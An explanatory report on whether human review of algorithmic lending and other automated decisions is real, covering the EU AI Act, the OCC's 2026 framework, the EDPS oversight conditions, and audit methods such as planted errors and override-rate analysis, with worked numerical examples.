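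Lawmakers could close part of the gap by making lenders compensate applicants when an error in processing their data changes the result. A broader duty to compensate every reliable borrower a lender turns away would punish lenders for reasonable predictions that turned out wrong. Under the narrower rule, the bank in the example would owe $1.2 million and would have good reason to demand a higher cap from its vendor or pay someone to compare the scores each week.

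## How can a firm, an examiner or a court tell whether human review is real?

The most direct test of human review is to give reviewers some wrong recommendations and count how many they notice. A signature doesn't show that anyone read the file. Other evidence, such as how often staff override the software or how long they spend on a case, is easier to collect but also easier to misread.

Regulators say reviewers need, among other things, training and authority, but the main standards don't set a minimum share of mistakes that reviewers must catch.

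### The AI Act's duties from December 2027

The EU's AI Act treats two uses of AI in finance as high-risk: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Software that detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit category. Fixed rules written entirely by people may not count as AI, so some of the rule-based systems common at German banks could fall outside the Act.

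Article 14 of the Act requires the company that develops a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes enabling them to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". These duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for both uses.

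Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act seems to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that its duty on automation bias will work as written. The developer controls the screen and the instructions, while the bank controls the workload and working conditions, which also cause the bias. A developer could try to meet the duty by adding a warning to the manual, but such warnings did little in Skitka's experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias.

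A breach would also be hard to prove, because awareness is a state of mind. An officer who accepts one wrong recommendation may have deferred to the software, or may have read the file and reached the same conclusion. Telling these apart usually requires examining many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that, for now, courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and the time stamps on each decision.

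To call a decision biased, you have to know what the right decision was, and people sometimes disagree about that. In one example, an employer's software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. If the developer requires the rate for women to be at least 80% of the rate for men, the result is unfair by that standard, because the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. The employer might still consider it fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the developer's standard.

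A law aimed only at excessive trust in software could also make reviewers distrust it too much. A developer that wants to avoid liability has a reason to design screens that encourage staff to reject recommendations, and some customers would then be refused loans that the software had correctly recommended.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

In the United States, the OCC published a framework for its bank examiners on 4 November 2026. It announced the framework in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin named after the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence. The framework deals mainly with generative AI and AI agents, while ordinary scoring models remain under the model-risk guidance of April 2026.

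The OCC suggests sorting each use of AI into one of four risk tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors for choosing the tier: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, how well the bank can explain the output, and where the system came from. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest tier, "Critical", and AI-assisted underwriting in the next, "High". The lowest tier is for tools that people fully control and that use no sensitive data.

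A bank could try to move a lending system down a tier by adding an officer who approves its output. An examiner should accept the lower tier only if that officer can change the system's decisions. In the law firm Steptoe's reading, the OCC framework's test is whether reviewers have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. A National Law Review summary adds that approving a high volume of cases may undermine oversight. Another of its summaries, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, warns that approval may not be meaningful if it amounts to little more than clicking a button.

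The OCC's framework for bank use of super intelligence is not binding. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it, and according to Crowell & Moring, departing from it is not enough by itself to justify a formal supervisory criticism. But the firm also advises banks that they may need records of approvals and interventions to back up their claims about oversight. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the level of human involvement "may be calibrated" to factors such as the consequences and the number of cases, so a bank could cite its high volume as a reason to review less.

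Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the OCC's framework ignores the fair-lending risks of algorithms that refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The OCC did include explainability among its factors and linked it to adverse action notices. But a system whose decisions are poorly explained may only be placed in a higher tier, which carries no fixed requirements.

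A footnote in the framework also gives a small example of the problem. The OCC (2026) discloses there that it prepared the document with the help of AI, and adds: "The content has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human." This may well be true, but a reader can't tell from it how long that person spent on the text.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, set out a more practical standard in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It takes four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues:

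- The reviewer has a way to intervene and override the system.
- The reviewer has the information needed to evaluate its decisions.
- The reviewer is in practice free to override it.
- The reviewer intends to reduce the risks to the people affected.

A firm can give reviewers the power to change a decision without giving them the time, guidance or support to use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had too many cases and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

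The fourth condition is less familiar, and a firm can easily undermine it with targets. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records with welfare claims to find people who had supposedly been overpaid. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices and had the power to stop wrong ones. But managers set targets for the number issued and rewarded staff for sending them, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

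These conditions help explain why review has failed but are less useful for proving that it works, because a reviewer can have the right software, documents, permissions and motives and still miss most errors. The EDPS also says that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the firm should presume that the decisions are automated. To apply that presumption, someone has to measure how heavily staff rely on the recommendations.

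### A 1% override rate

Overrides are easy to count, and a very low rate often makes people suspicious. An outside audit of VioGén, software that Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS treats this as a reason to ask whether the officers were using their own judgement, and rightly does not take the figure alone as settling the question.

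The following invented banks each make 10,000 decisions, and their staff override 1% of the recommendations.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors that staff correct | 80 | 50 |
| Correct recommendations that staff overturn | 20 | 50 |
| Total overrides | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Errors left after review | 40 | 1,000 |

An examiner can't tell from the override rate alone whether human review reduces errors. A bank with a good model and careful reviewers who remove most of its errors could have the same override rate as a bank with a poor model and passive reviewers who don't reduce its errors at all.

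A minimum override rate would make matters worse. If a regulator set the minimum at 5%, Bank A's staff would have to override at least 400 more recommendations, even though only 20 of those they now accept are wrong. Staff could also meet the target by changing minor terms on easy cases.

The override rate is more useful for noticing changes. If the rate at one branch falls from 4% to 1% in a month, and the software and applicants haven't changed, a manager should find out why. The branch may have hired new staff, or someone may have told existing staff to work faster.

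### Time per case

Time stamps can prove that a review didn't happen. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, the average review time that ProPublica calculated for Cigna's doctors. But a long review time doesn't prove that a review was careful, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it.

Average review times can mislead too. Suppose one officer spends two minutes on each of 100 files, while another spends 10 seconds on each of 90 files and 18 minutes on each of the other ten. Both average about two minutes per file, but the second officer has fully checked ten cases, while the first may not have fully checked any. Whether the second officer works well depends on how those ten were chosen, which an auditor can find out by looking at the other 90.

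A log of which documents the officer opened is better evidence of real review than review time alone. If an officer refuses an applicant over income without opening the payslips, the log shows it. Firms can keep such logs cheaply, but they shouldn't use them to set speed targets. An officer who knows that managers use the log to find slow workers will learn to open and close every document without reading it.

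### Overrides that prove right, and appeals that succeed

A firm can also check what share of overrides turned out to be right. More than half must be right for review to reduce the number of errors in yes-or-no decisions. But an officer can score well on this test while rarely overriding a decision. If she overrides ten refusals in a year and all ten borrowers repay, her record is perfect, even if she signed off on another 300 refusals of people who would also have repaid.

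A lender could find those people by approving some refused applicants at random and seeing who repays. In the earlier example, 80 of the 150 refused applicants would have repaid. If the lender approved 100 of them at random, about 53 would repay and 47 would default. At a profit of €1,000 per good loan and a loss of €5,000 per default, the test would cost about €182,000 and leave about 47 people with debts they couldn't pay. The lender can reduce both the loss and the number of defaults by testing only people just below the threshold. It can also have experts re-examine refusals, though their judgement is weaker evidence than whether borrowers repay.

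Successful appeals show that some signed decisions were wrong, but not how many, because few people appeal. Comparing success rates can still be informative. Suppose applicants win 40% of appeals against refusals that officers signed and 40% against refusals that software made alone. If officers had been catching mistakes, the refusals they signed should have survived appeal more often. The comparison is fair only if both groups of cases are similar, and banks usually send officers the harder ones. A lender could make the groups similar by sending a random half of its recommended refusals to officers for a few months and issuing the others automatically.

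Such a comparison also depends on how the appeals are heard. If the person hearing an appeal starts by reading the first officer's conclusion, they may repeat that officer's mistakes.

### An audit with 60 planted errors

Planted errors avoid most of these problems because the auditor knows the right answer in advance. Software already tests X-ray security screeners this way by showing them fictional threats at unpredictable times and immediately reporting whether they spotted each one. The EDPS recommends similar checks for people who oversee automated decisions.

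The lender with 1,000 applications a day could run an audit over 12 working days. Auditors copy 60 closed files, change the names and alter each file so that the recommendation is clearly wrong. They add five a day to the officers' queue, and the system blocks any letters or credit checks for these files. If the officers catch 12 of the 60, their detection rate is 20%.

Because 60 is a small sample, luck affects the result. One common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

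(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.20), n is the number of planted errors (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula gives 0.218 ± 0.100, so the officers' true catch rate is probably between about 12% and 32%. If the bank had told its regulator that officers catch most errors, the audit would be strong evidence against that claim. But the audit is too small to distinguish a catch rate of 15% from one of 30%. With 240 planted errors and 48 caught, the interval would narrow to about 15% to 26%.

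The calculation treats the 60 results as independent. With only four officers, one careful person might account for most of the 12, so the auditors should also look at each officer's results. The kind of error matters as well:

| Planted error | Files | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| The income figure contradicts a payslip in the file | 20 | 9 |
| The income figure is accurate but temporary | 20 | 3 |
| The credit score is wrong, with no sign of it in the file | 20 | 0 |
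| Total | 60 | 12 |

More time might help with the first two kinds, but it wouldn't help with the third, because the officer can't see the mistake.

The auditors also need to know how often officers overturn correct recommendations, because an officer who rejected everything would catch all 60 planted errors. Suppose experts confirm that the software's recommendations were correct for 540 real files from the same period, and officers overturned 11 of those recommendations, or 2%. At 18 minutes per file, one expert would need at least 23 working days to check them.

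If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, the officers correct 10 errors per 1,000 applications and spoil 19 correct recommendations. Even if they caught 32% of the errors, the top of the interval, they would correct only 16. The review therefore probably makes decisions worse. The auditors shouldn't be certain, because 11 is a small number, and if the true rate of spoiled recommendations were 1%, the review would roughly break even.

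In this kind of test, auditors can plant only the errors they think of, and officers may recognise a fake file or warn one another. The errors must also be rare. If auditors made one file in ten wrong, officers would soon notice and check more carefully than usual, whereas five planted errors a day among 1,000 files is only 0.5%. In transaction monitoring, the bank has to feed suspicious test payments into the monitoring system, as well as planting false alerts in an investigator's queue, to find out whether the payments trigger alerts.

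A firm that dislikes a test result may be tempted to repeat the test until it gets a better one. The EDPS calls for regular external audits, which would make this harder, especially if the auditors write down what counts as a pass before they begin.

### One refusal in court

An examiner can look at thousands of decisions, but a court often has to decide about one. A catch rate of 20% suggests that this bank's officers would probably have missed a particular kind of error, but a judge can't determine from it whether the officer read this applicant's file.

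The judge can learn more from what happened in the case, including which documents the officer opened, how much time passed between opening the file and signing it, and whether the officer had permission to change the result. Records of similar cases can show whether officers ever used that permission. Uber lost its case in Amsterdam partly because it didn't provide such evidence. National Law Review advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important outputs, including the inputs, approvals and overrides.

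A customer can't collect this evidence herself. If courts required her to prove that the officer hadn't read the file, firms would benefit from keeping no records. It is fairer to expect the firm to show that the review took place, since the firm decides what to record.

### What better review costs

Officers are less likely to defer to the software if they record their own decision before they see its recommendation. Doing this for all 1,000 daily applications, at 18 minutes each, would take 43 reviewers. With about two more reviewers, the lender could do it for 50 randomly chosen applications a day and compare the results with the rest. If officers agree with the software in 85% of cases when they decide first, but in 99% when they see its recommendation first, the recommendation is changing many of their decisions. The gap doesn't show whether those changes make the decisions better or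 worse.

Showing officers the model's reasons is cheaper, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments for depression. When the software recommended the wrong drug and gave a simple, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. The EDPS also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the tasks are difficult and the explanations are simple, and Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations can increase it. Perhaps an explanation helps when it makes the answer quicker to check and harms when it only makes the answer sound plausible. An officer who sees "Income of €2,400 a month, from the March payslip" rather than just "Insufficient income" knows which document to check.

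A lender can also have its four officers fully check 93 applications in the same working day, before any letters go out, instead of taking a quick look at every one. The table assumes that a full check catches 80% of errors and wrongly changes 0.5% of correct recommendations, and that the quick look performs as it did in the audit.

| | Quick look at all 1,000 | Full check of 93 at random | Full check of 93 where errors are three times as common |
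|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations among them | 50 | about 5 | about 14 |
| Errors caught | 10 | about 4 | about 11 |
| Correct recommendations spoiled | 19 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| Effect on total errors | 9 more | about 3 fewer | about 11 fewer |

The approach in the last column makes the best use of the officers' time if the lender knows where errors are common. The lender can learn this only by having officers review some randomly chosen cases, so it might choose 20 at random and the other 73 by risk.

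The other 907 applicants then get no human review. The EDPS warns that sampling can miss errors affecting the groups the software serves worst, and that later checks come too late for anyone already harmed. The lender would also have to treat those 907 decisions as solely automated and meet the legal conditions for them. Treating them this way is more honest than having officers sign them, but it may cost the lender more than the officers' time, especially in the EU.

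Some firms ask two people to approve each important decision. The EDPS distinguishes between having the second person check the first one's decision and having both people decide without seeing each other's answers. Deciding separately takes about twice the staff time of a single review, but both people can work at the same time, and neither can defer to the other.

Finally, firms have to protect people who override the software. The EDPS argues that reviewers can exercise real control only if they don't fear the consequences of doing so. Protecting them costs money because some of the loans they approve will default. A lender might let each officer make ten overrides a month without a manager's permission and judge the officer on the whole year's results. At the earlier figures, the lender loses €20,000 on a month's overrides if five of the ten loans default. An officer whose overrides keep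 ending in default needs more training or a smaller allowance.

The lender should still record officers' reasons, or officers could use their freedom to favour some applicants over others, as Massachusetts alleged at Earnest. Asking for reasons only when officers disagree with the automated recommendation makes it easier to agree. The lender could instead ask for a written reason in a random tenth of all cases, whatever the officer decided.

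### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies and found two problems. People mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms by giving officials and the public a false sense of security and letting agencies and vendors shift blame to the human reviewer.

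A bank can also use human review to justify a bad model. Suppose a manager approves software that is wrong in 10% of cases because officers will catch the mistakes. If they catch 20% of those mistakes, as in the audit, 8% of all recommendations are still wrong, and the officers add errors of their own. Without the officers, someone might have insisted on a better model. The EDPS similarly warns that firms may put off testing and improving a system because they expect people to catch its defects.

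Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review the justification before the agency could use the system.

One reply is that firms need not rely on human oversight alone. The EDPS treats it as one safeguard among several, which can complement good testing without replacing it. That principle is sensible, but Green is concerned with how organisations behave. A firm under pressure to cut costs may spend less on testing once it can cite human review as a safeguard.

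Johann Laux, a co-author of the paper on automation bias, has proposed rules based on distrust of reviewers. In the EDPS's summary of his principles, organisations would have to justify each system, rotate the people who oversee it and involve several people in decisions. Those people would have narrow mandates, anyone affected could go to court, and the organisation would test its oversight and publish the results. Laux's principles incorporate much of Green's argument, since they are designed for reviewers who will sometimes fail, but the remedy is to check reviewers rather than give up on them.

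Green was also writing about governments. A bank's customers don't vote on its lending software, and public hearings on every credit model would be slow and might reveal how to game the models. A regulator or an independent auditor could take the public's place, although an examiner who works with the bank every year may also become too trusting.

A stricter burden of proof can harm people by delaying software that would make better decisions about them. The human underwriters at the American car lender did worse than the software, and loan examiners in Britain held immigrants to a higher standard. If banks must prove that their software works, they should test the people it would replace in the same way, including with planted errors.

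A regulator could apply Green's argument to banks without banning anything. It could first assess whether the software is good enough to use without a reviewer, and then count human review as a safeguard only to the extent that an audit has measured a benefit. The bank with the 10% error rate could not count its officers' signatures as a safeguard, and would have to improve the software, give the officers enough time to find its mistakes, or stop using it.
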